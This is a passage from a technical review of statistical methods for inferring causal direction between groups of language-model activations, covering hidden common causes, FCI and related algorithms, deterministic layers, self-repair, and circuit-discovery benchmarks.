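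A direction that works for reading a concept from a model may also fail for writing one into it. Wang and Reid used directions that correspond to words, found without a sparse autoencoder. In Huginn, another looped model, they could redirect content the model had computed itself into different words 98% of the time, but the model never named a concept they injected from outside (0 of 97).

### Which directions are still unknown?

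The causal direction between two groups remains unknown when some of the connections or part of the log is hidden. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only its text. A company's assistant may combine several models with a search tool and a shared memory, and its log may record what each part produced but not what each part read. If two agents edit the same document and the log keeps only one version a day, we may not know which agent is responding to the other.

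We could learn something new from a statistical test in such cases. But these systems are also likely to contain feedback, so anyone using 2G-VecCI on them would first have to argue that the influence runs only one way.

When we have the weights and a complete log, the remaining question is mediation. If the features for dangerous requests are at layer 3 and those for apologies are at layer 9, the wiring shows that the first group is upstream, but not how much of its effect on a refusal passes through the second. Removing the second group and checking whether the refusal goes away isn't enough to measure this, because later layers can partly compensate for a missing component.

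## What do hidden common causes do to the inferred direction?

A hidden common cause creates problems for the two-group method when it affects both groups, but does little harm when it affects only one. Wahl and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects both groups, and they list hidden common causes among the main weaknesses of their work. Almost any two groups of features in a neural network have several hidden common causes.

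### Where they come from

The most obvious hidden common cause is the prompt. A network calculates every activation from it, so one word can affect features at layer 3 and layer 9 by separate routes. The parts of a prompt also depend on each other. Medical questions, for example, are more likely to sound anxious than cooking questions, so features for medicine and anxiety will tend to be active together even if neither affects the other. This dependence comes from the collection of prompts, so the method could infer a different direction in the same network from a different collection.

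Correlations in the training text work differently because the weights are fixed before anyone records activations. The training text therefore doesn't vary from sample to sample, but it does shape what each feature responds to. If two concepts nearly always appeared together in training, the network may have learned one feature for both, which would make that feature a collider between them.

Activations left out of both groups can also be hidden common causes, since anything an earlier layer computes can affect both groups. If layer 1 detects that a text is in French, the result may still be in the residual stream at layers 3 and 9, and features at both layers can depend on it. Choosing groups at neighbouring layers doesn't help, because the stream carries the result to the second group without passing through the features in the first.

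Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study an extreme case in which early layers of many language models write a few huge values into the stream. Later layers use these values to direct attention. As a result, in the models they tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance at the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component. In each sparse autoencoder, 38 to 106 features partly align with this direction and together reconstruct it. If X and Y contain such features from two different layers, the huge values are a common cause of both groups.

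These features also make it harder to choose sensible groups. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions had no match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start. A researcher who builds groups from the most important features may be testing groups that exist in only one training run of the autoencoder.

### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoder features are only readouts of the activations, so the activations at layer 3 are, strictly speaking, a hidden common cause of the layer 3 features and of everything at layer 9. We can ignore this only if the features reconstruct the activations well enough to be interchangeable with them.

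Templeton and colleagues' features missed up to 35% of the variance. Some newer autoencoders appear to do far better, but Delisle and Tan show that the dominant direction inflates their scores. An autoencoder rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, so if it accounts for a share w of the variance, then

$$\text{share missed overall} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{share missed outside that direction}$$

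For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.9989. The autoencoder accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, autoencoders of the same type missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction. Removing the dominant direction before training and restoring it afterwards cut the missed share by a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models.

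The missing part also carries causal effects. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li (2026) examined public autoencoders that left 6% to 22% of the variance unexplained in three small language models. In one experiment, Li changed a feature and predicted how the features two layers later would respond. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change, predicting from the full residual stream gave an error of 0.05. Predicting through the features of the layer in between gave errors of 0.88 and 1.00, because this leaves out changes in the part of that layer that its features don't reconstruct.

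The same omission affects predictions of behaviour. Karl Li inserted predicted feature changes into a model that chooses the verb form agreeing with a subject, and kept the reconstruction error at its old value. With the more accurate of two sets of feature predictions, the predicted change in the model's preference was off by an average of 0.285 logits (the model's raw scores). Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, and the less accurate set gave 0.146, so more accurate feature predictions don't guarantee more accurate output predictions. This test covered one task and one pair of layers in a model with 70 million parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

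### A confident mistake

Suppose that Z₁ measures how medical a prompt is and Z₂ how anxious it sounds, and that nobody records either. Features X₁ and X₂ each respond to one of these properties, Y₁ responds to both, and Y₂ responds only to the first:

$$X_1 := Z_1 + e_1, \quad X_2 := Z_2 + e_2, \quad Y_1 := Z_1 + Z_2 + e_3, \quad Y_2 := Z_1 + e_4$$

Z₁, Z₂ and the noise terms are independent and normal, with variance 1. Neither group causes the other. The numbers that follow are a new calculation from the published algorithm, not a result that Wahl and colleagues report.

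X₁ and X₂ are independent. Their covariance matrix given Y is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

so their partial correlation is −0.2/√(1.4 × 1.6), or about −0.13.

| Pair | Conditioning on | Correlation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | nothing | 0 | no |
| X₁, X₂ | Y | −0.13 | yes |
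| Y₁, Y₂ | nothing | 0.41 | yes |
| Y₁, Y₂ | X | 0.29 | yes |

Group X gains its only possible link, and group Y keeps the link it already had. The score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, and the algorithm returns "X is the cause of Y" at any threshold below 1. 2G-VecCI.PC and 2G-VecCI.Full give the same result because neither group has a third variable to condition on.

Conditioning on the collider Y₁ opens the path X₁ ← Z₁ → Y₁ ← Z₂ → X₂, which creates the false link between X₁ and X₂. The algorithm infers that Y can't be the cause, which is true here, but then treats X as the only alternative.

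Even the first of those steps can fail. If Y₂ also affects X₁, so that X₁ := Z₁ + 0.5Y₂ + e₁, then Y is the cause. But conditioning on Y makes the added term constant, so the partial correlation between X₁ and X₂ is still −0.13. Y₁ and Y₂ also stay dependent given X, with a partial correlation of 0.11. The score is still 1, which leads to the wrong conclusion that X causes Y.

More data makes the mistake more likely. In the original example, a test at the 1% level detects the dependence between X₁ and X₂ given Y about a quarter of the time with 200 samples, half the time with 370, 80% of the time with 650 and 99% of the time with 1,300. Very small samples can lead to the same mistake because the test may miss the dependence between Y₁ and Y₂ given X, which also counts as evidence that X is the cause. With 100 samples, this happens more than a third of the time.

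The method has detected that Y₁ mixes two properties that are separate in X. If later layers of a network tend to mix properties more, the method could often identify the earlier group as the cause even when that group has no effect on the later one. Agreement between the method's results and the layer order would then be weak evidence that the method works.

One remedy is to record the hidden properties and add them to every conditioning set. In the original example, recording either Z₁ or Z₂ brings the score to zero. With an imperfect label, the method still makes the mistake but needs more samples to do so. If we record Z₁ with added noise of variance 1, the partial correlation shrinks to −0.10 and the score is still 1, although reaching 80% now takes about 1,150 samples. Recording the whole of an earlier layer doesn't help either, because that layer determines the later ones and the tests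 have nothing left to detect.

### FCI

The FCI algorithm is the standard way to handle hidden common causes. Averin and colleagues explain that it drops the PC algorithm's assumption that there are none, but still needs the Markov property, faithfulness and correct test results.

FCI starts as PC does, by deleting the link between two variables if conditioning on some set of other variables makes them independent. It then searches again with larger sets, because when there are hidden causes, the set needed may include variables that are not neighbours of either one. Finally, it marks the ends of the remaining links. An arrowhead means that the variable at that end doesn't cause the other, a tail (a plain end) means that it does, and a circle means that the tests don't determine which.

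| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps indirectly, and they may also share a hidden cause |
| A ↔ B | neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| A ∘→ B | B doesn't cause A, but A may cause B |
| A ∘–∘ B | undetermined |

In the original example, FCI deletes the links X₁ – X₂ and X₂ – Y₂, since both pairs are independent. Y₁ must then be a collider, and the output is

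X₁ ∘→ Y₁ ←∘ X₂

Y₂ ∘→ Y₁

X₁ ∘–∘ Y₂

Three of the eight edge ends have arrowheads and five have circles. FCI correctly finds that Y₁ causes none of the other variables. Unlike 2G-VecCI, it doesn't infer that X is the cause, but it can't rule that out either. The graph X₁ → Y₁ ← X₂ with X₁ → Y₂ → Y₁ implies the same independences, so no method that relies on independences alone could tell a real effect of X from a shared cause.

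An extra variable can help, as latitude did at the weather stations. Suppose W affects X₁ and has no other effect on these variables. W and Y₁ are independent, so X₁ is a collider between them, and FCI marks the link as X₁ ↔ Y₁. This shows that X₁ and Y₁ share a hidden cause and that neither affects the other. To use this in a network, we would need something in the prompt that affects one feature in X and can affect Y only through that feature.

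Users can also give FCI any marks they already know, such as those that follow from layer order. If X is at layer 3 and Y is at layer 9, every link between the groups has an arrowhead at Y. The marks at the X end then indicate whether X affects Y at all, but in the example all three remain undetermined.

FCI can also handle *selection bias*, which arises when the variables affect which samples enter the data. For example, if a researcher keeps only prompts that the model refused, two independent causes of refusal will become dependent. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995) showed in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* that FCI's output is still correct under selection bias if we read it differently, but usually tells us less.

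FCI is less reliable with real samples. *Iterative Causal Discovery in the Possible Presence of Latent Confounders* (2021) notes that FCI tends to delete many true links and needs many tests with large conditioning sets. The paper's algorithm gradually widens its search for separating sets, so users can stop it at any point and still have a correct but less detailed graph.

### Hidden causes between groups

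Two recent methods handle groups of variables that may have hidden common causes. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (Ruiz de Vargas, Padh and Kilbertus, 2025) introduces the first, Cluster-FCI, which looks for links between single variables. The user, not the method, supplies the direction between groups, in a graph that shows which groups may affect which others and which pairs of groups may share hidden causes. Cluster-FCI rules out the links and directions that this graph forbids, then runs FCI's tests one group at a time, in causal order.

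Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues prove that every link, arrowhead and tail in the output is correct if the group graph and all test results are correct and there is no selection bias. They also show that the output can omit information that the group graph contained. For instance, it cannot represent that one variable both affects another and shares a hidden cause with it.

In the worked example, Cluster-FCI's output depends on what the user states about the groups. If the user states, correctly, that the groups share hidden causes and neither affects the other, Cluster-FCI marks all three links between them with ↔. If the user states that X affects Y and that there are no hidden causes, it marks all three as arrows from X to Y, and no test contradicts them. If the user allows both possibilities, the marks at the X ends of the three links stay undetermined, as they do with FCI.

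A network's architecture determines the order of its groups. But the residual stream links most pairs of groups, and the prompt could be a common cause of all of them, so an accurate group graph would rule out few links.

Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with normally distributed noise, 15 to 36 variables and 300 to 3,000 samples. The table gives averages over 1,620 random graphs for each setting.

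| Hidden causes | Method | Real links found | Real arrowheads found | Reported arrowheads that were right | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| between groups too | FCI | 18% | 10% | 20% | 1,585 |
| between groups too | Cluster-FCI | 20% | 16% | 24% | 918 |
| only inside groups | FCI | 71% | 46% | 71% | 1,686 |
| only inside groups | Cluster-FCI | 72% | 50% | 81% | 959 |

Cluster-FCI needed a little over half as many tests as FCI. When hidden causes could affect more than one group, the case that matters for networks, it missed 84% of the true arrowheads, mostly because it missed the links altogether. About three quarters of the arrowheads it reported were wrong. The two settings also differed in graph size and in how the researchers generated the graphs, so hidden causes between groups may not explain the whole gap.

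The second method, L2C (short for "Local to Cluster"), is meant for cases where the user doesn't know the groups. Zongyu Li (2026), in *From Local to Cluster*, describes four steps:

1. Find each variable's direct causes and effects with a method that allows hidden common causes.
2. Group variables that have similar causes and effects, unless the user has supplied groups.
3. Keep at most three variables from each group, to represent its outgoing arrows, its incoming arrows and its links through hidden causes.
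4. Use the resulting group graph to derive a formula for the effect of one group on another from observational data, if such a formula exists.

L2C assumes the Markov property and faithfulness for the individual variables. Zongyu Li argues, largely from earlier theorems, that any formula the method derives is correct for every graph of individual variables that fits the group graph, and that keeping only three variables per group doesn't change which effects have a formula. Neither result shows that the second step finds the right groups.

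The third step also requires knowing whether each link is an outgoing arrow, an incoming arrow or the result of a hidden cause. FCI leaves this undetermined in the worked example, and the description of L2C includes no rule for such cases.

According to the abstract of the April 2026 version, L2C beats existing methods in "extensive experiments". But the paper contains a plan for these experiments, which would compare L2C with methods including 2G-VecCI, and an "Expected Results" section with no measurements. So the paper gives no evidence of how often L2C is right or how many links it would leave undirected.

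## What happens when activations are fully determined or compensate for one another?

Recording more of a network's activations removes hidden common causes. If X contains every activation at layer 3, anything earlier can affect layer 9 only through X, so no hidden variable can affect both layers separately. But a network adds no randomness between its layers, so X determines layer 9 exactly. This breaks faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the causal graph. Faithfulness also fails when effects cancel, and some parts of a language model do partly cancel others.

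### Exact functions

If Y = f(X), every variable in Y is constant among samples with the same X. A constant is independent of everything, so any test between variables in Y, conditional on X, will indicate independence, even for two variables that directly affect each other.

Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, describe how the PC algorithm fails on the chain X → Y → Z when X fully determines Y, so that Y = f(X). Because X fixes Y, Y and Z are independent given X, and the algorithm deletes the real link between them. It also correctly deletes the link between X and Z, which are independent given Y. Z is left with no links, although it depends on both X and Y.

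Ninad and colleagues point out that members of one group may almost determine each other, as neighbouring boxes on a temperature grid do. Even this can make faithfulness fail inside the group, including when it holds between groups. This is a problem for 2G-VecCI, which tests only inside groups. If Y₁ and Y₂ are nearly copies, 2G-VecCI.Full may find no link from Y₃ to either, because each adds almost no information about Y₃ once the other is known.

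According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), some methods try to work around deterministic relations by leaving out the determined variables, and others by adding tests that detect them, but these methods don't allow for hidden common causes. Leaving out the determined variables wouldn't help with a network, because the prompt determines every activation within a single pass, so none would remain.

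The failure is a problem for the two-group method because X and Y determine each other. If X determined Y but Y did not determine X, the failure might help, because Y would lose all its links given X, which counts as evidence that X is the cause.

### Distinct prompts give distinct states

One might expect later layers to discard information, so that many prompts end in the same internal state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. Write r(s; θ) for the final state at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. After any finite number T of training steps, with probability one,

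$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

The theorem covers transformers that read text from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Their components must be real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness that common activation functions such as GELU have. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must use gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1.

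The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights:

1. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. One can choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts, which rules out the first option. Random initial weights therefore separate them with probability one.
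3. A training step can stretch or bend a region of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore keeps the states apart.

The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The theorem treats weights as real numbers, whereas computers store a limited number of digits, so it needs checking on real models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two states less than 10⁻⁶ apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

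For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again no two states coincided, and none coincided in models with weights rounded to as few as four bits. An algorithm that reads the states at every position of one layer recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly.

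So layer 9 determines the prompt, and the prompt determines layer 3. Given all of Y, every member of X is constant too.

### The score when each group determines the other

Wahl and colleagues don't consider this case, but the result follows from their definition of the direction score. The derivation and the example below are new. If each group determines the other, no links remain in either group after conditioning, so both conditional densities are zero and

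$$\text{score} = \left(0 - \text{density}(G_X)\right) - \left(0 - \text{density}(G_Y)\right) = \text{density}(G_Y) - \text{density}(G_X)$$

The method then names the group with fewer internal links as the cause, whichever way the arrows run.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent and normal with variance 1, and let

$$Y_1 := X_1 + X_2, \qquad Y_2 := X_1$$

X₁ and X₂ have no link, while Y₁ and Y₂ have a correlation of 0.71. The score is 1 − 0 = 1, and the method correctly returns "X is the cause of Y".

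Now suppose that Y comes first. Y₁ and Y₂ are normal with variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and

$$X_1 := Y_2, \qquad X_2 := Y_1 - Y_2$$

X₁ and X₂ are again independent with variance 1, and all four variables have the same joint distribution as before. The score is therefore still 1, and the method again returns "X is the cause of Y", which is now wrong and would be wrong even with unlimited data. The earlier worked example used the first pair of equations but added independent noise to Y, so X₁ and X₂ could still vary when Y was fixed.

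For whole layers, the inferred direction would depend on which layer has more links between its activations, and that depends on how we describe the layer. If we replaced each layer's activations with their principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction, partial correlation tests would find no links in either layer and the score would be zero.

In real tests, the residuals would still vary, because the map from layer 3 to layer 9 is nonlinear and a linear regression only approximates it. That variation is regression error, which a better regression would shrink. A link between two residuals may therefore only mean that the regression made similar errors on both activations.

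### Small groups and shared noise

The groups don't have to be whole layers. If X is ten features at layer 3 and Y is ten features at layer 9, Y still varies when X is fixed, because the rest of layer 3 also affects Y. The rest of the network could therefore serve as the noise.

In principle, even small groups of activations can determine each other. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues should also work for a single coordinate of the state, so one activation, read with unlimited precision, would almost surely identify the prompt and therefore every other activation. But this information is spread over far more decimal places than a test can use, much like the digits that Shah and Peters hid inside a variable, so at the precision of a real test, small groups do vary given each other. The argument also doesn't apply to sparse autoencoder features, because they are exactly zero on most tokens.

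The more serious problem is that this noise isn't independent of X. Suppose the effects are linear and write

$$Y = AX + U$$

where A is the real effect of X and U is what the rest of layer 3 contributes. The network computed the rest of layer 3 from the same prompts as X, so X partly predicts U. Write U = BX + V, where V is the part that X doesn't predict. Then

$$Y = (A + B)X + V$$

Observational data determine only the sum A + B. Like a hidden common cause, B can therefore lead the method to identify X as the cause even if A is zero.

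Recording more of layer 3 makes U smaller, which reduces how large B and V can be. When the whole layer is recorded, both are zero, which removes the confounding but also the variation that the tests require. A small group avoids this trade-off only if its features are unrelated, across the prompts, to everything else at their layer that affects Y.

### Does the trace method escape?

The trace method doesn't test conditional independence, and Janzing and colleagues designed it to work for deterministic relations as well as noisy ones. In the two-variable example, its mismatch Δ is 0 from X to Y and −0.81 from Y to X, so it identifies X as the cause. It gives this result for both systems because their data are the same. The reason to trust the result is that the second system requires a coincidence, in which X₂ subtracts exactly the multiple of Y₂ that makes X₂ independent of X₁.

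*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) extends this reasoning to nonlinear functions. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y := X². The values of Y cluster near zero, where the reverse function, the square root, is steepest. If Y were the cause, this match between its distribution and the function would be a coincidence. The paper's method averages the logarithm of the slope over the data and takes the direction with the negative average as the causal one. Here the average is −0.31 from X to Y and +0.31 from Y to X, so the method infers that X causes Y. The trace method for noiseless linear relations is a special case of this theory.

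Daniušis and colleagues justify this by assuming that the cause's distribution and the function "correspond to independent mechanisms of nature". That assumption is doubtful for a trained network, because training adjusts a layer's weights using the activations it receives. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes that weights and activations become aligned in every fully connected layer. Roughly, each layer comes to stretch its input most in the directions where that input is largest.

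Alignment of this kind would violate the trace method's assumption, but it needn't make the method infer the wrong direction. For a noiseless linear map between groups of equal size, the two values of Δ add up to a fixed negative number, −L, so if Δ in the causal direction is a, the reverse value is −L − a. If the weights stretch the most variable directions, a is positive, the reverse value is further from zero, and the method still chooses correctly. For example, if four independent variables have variances of 1, 3, 1 and 3 and squared coefficients of 1, 3, 1 and 3, the two values are 0.22 and −0.51. With strong alignment, however, the significance test may reject both causal directions and wrongly suggest a hidden common cause. The method chooses the wrong direction only if the weights shrink the most variable directions enough to make a less than −L/2.

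The residual stream is probably a bigger obstacle. It may change little from one layer to the next, and the trace method can't tell cause from effect when the map between layers stretches every direction about equally. That map is also nonlinear, so the method's guarantees don't apply.

### When effects cancel

In an earlier weather example, higher stations were colder but also drier, and the two effects of altitude on snow cancelled exactly. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) explain in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* that conditional independence tests can't detect this kind of cancellation among three variables. Altitude and snow are independent but become dependent given temperature. The graph altitude → temperature ← snow implies the same pattern, so the PC algorithm would infer that snow affects temperature.

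Exact cancellations should be rare in nature, but near-cancellations may be common. Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, simulated random nonlinear systems and estimated the strength of the weakest dependence each graph implied. Even with six variables and few links, that dependence exceeded a correlation of 0.03 in only about half of the systems, and 0.1 in about a fifth. In another experiment, they searched every possible graph over five variables for each of 90 systems. The search recovered the right structure (up to arrows that the data can't orient) in 34 systems with 2,500 samples and in 35 with 8,000.

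A network's weights aren't random. Training adjusts all of them together, so it can produce cancellations that would be unlikely by chance.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found a kind of cancellation in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. They then *ablated* one layer at a time, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer.

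When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. The pattern was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the removed contribution explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues call the increased contribution of later attention layers the *Hydra effect*. The general name for such compensation is *self-repair*.

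They describe two simple mechanisms that could produce this compensation, and these look different in observational data. In *erasure*, a later component always subtracts some of what an earlier one adds, so it subtracts less when the earlier one is gone. Because this cancellation also happens in normal operation, it weakens the correlation between the earlier component and the output. A *backup* does nothing until the main component fails, so its output is constant in normal operation and no observational test can link it to anything.

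In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied backup components in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) supply much of the signal for the name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and effect when removed alone as an irrelevant component.

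Real backups may not be perfectly dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is present before anyone removes anything. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the signal for judging a statement true or false. They changed this signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured the contribution E of 81 later units to the judgement. A backup that switched on only after a loss would show a flat line and then a jump. Most units instead followed a straight line,

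$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 units. It was negative for 52 of them, which means that they oppose the signal in normal operation too. Ahmad and colleagues had selected units that promote or suppress words about truth, so this share may not be typical, and they tested only one task. But they also tested ten heads in the circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, and seven of them fitted the line with a negative slope.

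This makes erasure the better explanation for much of what they measured, and it means self-repair can distort observational data. Suppose a component adds x to the output, the rest of the network subtracts a fixed share of x, and everything else in the output varies independently with the same variance as x. Without compensation, the expected correlation between x and the output reaches the 1% significance level with about 13 samples. If the rest of the network cancels 70% of x, this takes about 80.

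Cancellation can be nearly exact in small models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six models from the Pythia family on the same kind of name task. They removed heads that retrieve the name until the direct loss was 0.5 logits. In the smallest model (410 million parameters), the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than the loss. If it responded to ordinary variation in the same way, the correlation would be slightly negative and take about 670 samples to detect. In the largest model (12 billion parameters), the rest of the network restored only about 0.12 logits.

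Much of the difference comes from later heads that suppress the name the model is about to give. Their normal effect was about 25% of the model's preference for the right name in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. In the smaller models, this preference is stronger in the middle layers than in the final output, because later layers reduce it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the suppression develops during training to correct the excess. The suppression and the excess broadly rose and fell together in the models they followed through training, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. If the trend with size holds beyond this task, cancellation may be a smaller problem in larger models.

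A component that opposes another can also make the two-group method return the wrong direction. Let

$$X_2 := X_1 + e_1, \qquad Y_1 := X_1 + e_2, \qquad Y_2 := X_1 - 0.5\,Y_1 + e_3$$

where X₁ and the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. Y₂ partly counteracts Y₁. If we set Y₁ to zero, the response of Y₂ to X₁ doubles, which would look like self-repair.

| Pair | Conditioning on | Correlation | Link |
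|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | nothing | 0.71 | yes |
| X₁, X₂ | Y | 0.50 | yes |
| Y₁, Y₂ | nothing | 0 | no |
| Y₁, Y₂ | X | −0.45 | yes |

Y₁ and Y₂ share the cause X₁, which makes them rise together, but Y₁ also lowers Y₂ by just enough to cancel this correlation. Conditioning on X removes the influence of the shared cause and leaves the direct effect of Y₁ on Y₂. The score is 0 − 1 = −1, so the method returns "Y is the cause of X", although every arrow between the groups runs from X to Y.

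The match doesn't have to be exact to cause this mistake. If the coefficient is −0.4 instead of −0.5, the correlation between Y₁ and Y₂ is 0.11, and an estimate of that size is significant at the 1% level only with about 500 samples. With 200 samples, the method would usually make the same mistake. With many more, it would find the link both with and without conditioning, and the score would be zero.

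## What has been recovered from activations without intervening?

No published study appears to have applied 2G-VecCI, or any other test of causal direction between two groups of variables, to a neural network's activations. The closest studies draw graphs over individual tokens, components or features. Some take the direction of the arrows from layer order, while others infer it from the data, even between features that the network doesn't connect.

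### Early attempts

Constraint-based discovery reached transformers by way of their attention weights. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, start from the attention matrix A of a model's last layer, in which each row holds the weights that one token gives to all the tokens. They treat

$$C = AA^{\top}$$

as the covariance matrix of the tokens, compute partial correlations from it, and pass these to a relative of FCI. The result is a separate causal graph for each text. The formula assumes that the values that attention averages are uncorrelated across tokens.

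Attention weights in such a model are all positive, so every entry of C is also positive and no two tokens are exactly independent without conditioning. The test can therefore find a pair like altitude and latitude, which are independent until we condition on a collider, only if it treats small correlations as zero.

Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to explain how a model classified film reviews, by finding the smallest set of words that changes the classification when masked. For reviews of 60 tokens, their sets averaged 3.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for two methods that use the attention weights directly. The nodes in these graphs are input tokens, so a graph can identify the word "bad" as a reason for a negative classification, but not the internal features that respond to it. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024), a follow-up on Othello and chess,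 uses graphs whose nodes are the moves of a game.

*Neuron Dependency Graphs* treats each neuron as on or off and draws an arrow wherever one neuron's state almost always implies another's. These arrows may not match the order of computation. If a neuron for spaniels is on only when a neuron for dogs is on, the arrow runs from spaniels to dogs, whichever the network computes first. *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) comes closer to working with groups, since it merges layers with redundant computations and treats each merged group as one causal node. However, it finds the links between nodes by changing the network's inputs, which is an intervention.

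### Regression in layer order

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, present the most developed attempt that uses only recorded activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, looks for a *circuit*, the set of components and links that carries out a particular task. It puts the activations into a matrix H, with one row per activation and one column per input, and chooses weights A that minimise

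$$\lVert H - A^{\top}H \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

A *lasso* regression predicts each activation as a weighted sum of the activations that the network computes before it. It chooses the weights that minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, and each nonzero weight becomes an arrow from the earlier activation to the later one.

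Layer order sets the direction of every arrow, and the regression determines only which arrows to keep. Yin and colleagues treat the weights as a way to rank links, not as causal effects, and don't claim to have a true causal model. Their reasons are that activations are deterministic, that the residual stream carries information around the components they record, and that the network isn't linear.

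Determinism is less of a problem here than in 2G-VecCI, because a regression can still run when one layer determines the next. But it can make the choice of link arbitrary. If layer 6 copies a value from layer 3, both copies predict layer 9 equally well, and the data can't show which copy a component at layer 9 uses.

### A benchmark with known answers

Checking such a method requires networks whose circuits are known. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers for this purpose in *InterpBench*. They chose a circuit and replaced the value of one of its parts with that part's value on another input. They then trained a transformer so that the same replacement in the matching component changed its output in the same way.

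A network can pass this test even when components outside the circuit also affect its output, so Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues added a second penalty that applies whenever a replacement outside the circuit changes the output.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 of the synthetic networks and on a small transformer trained to do a simplified version of the "Mary and John" name task. The transformer's circuit was also chosen in advance, although they call this model real. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and with a refinement called EAP-ig. They scored each method by *structural Hamming distance*, the number of wrong or missing links.

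The first and third columns below are from the paper. The second is a new calculation from the paper's results for each network. The last row shows the score of a method that reports no links.

| Method | Errors per network, all 17 | Errors per network, 16 synthetic | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 2.35 | 16.3 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 2.19 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 3.08 | 33.7 |
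| Empty graph | – | 3.31 | – |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times faster. A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors (2.84) but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

CircuitLasso looks less impressive when compared with an empty graph, which contains no links. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 links in total, an average of 3.3 each, and nine of the circuits have just two. CircuitLasso makes about one error fewer per circuit than the empty graph, and EAP barely beats the empty graph. CircuitLasso does worse than the empty graph on three circuits and equally well on two.

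On the synthetic networks, CircuitLasso finds about 23 of the 53 links and reports seven false ones, all in two networks. About three in four of the links it reports are therefore real, but a missing link is only weak evidence that none exists. Missed links make up 81% of its errors, compared with 75% for EAP-ig and 72% for EAP.

The name task looks harder. The averages in the table imply that CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each made about 16 errors on it, while EAP, the least accurate method on the synthetic networks, made about 12. One task is too few to rank the methods, but this result suggests that the ranking could change on larger circuits.

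### From components to features

The speed matters most for sparse autoencoder features, because there are so many of them. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 Small, using autoencoders with 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They predicted each layer's features from the previous layer's, then traced the strongest links backwards.

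Some of the resulting paths are easy to interpret. In one, a feature for words ending in "-self" at layer 12 traces back to similar features at layers 11, 10, 9 and 8. In another, an arrow runs from a feature for hunger or thirst at layer 9 to a feature for eating at layer 10.

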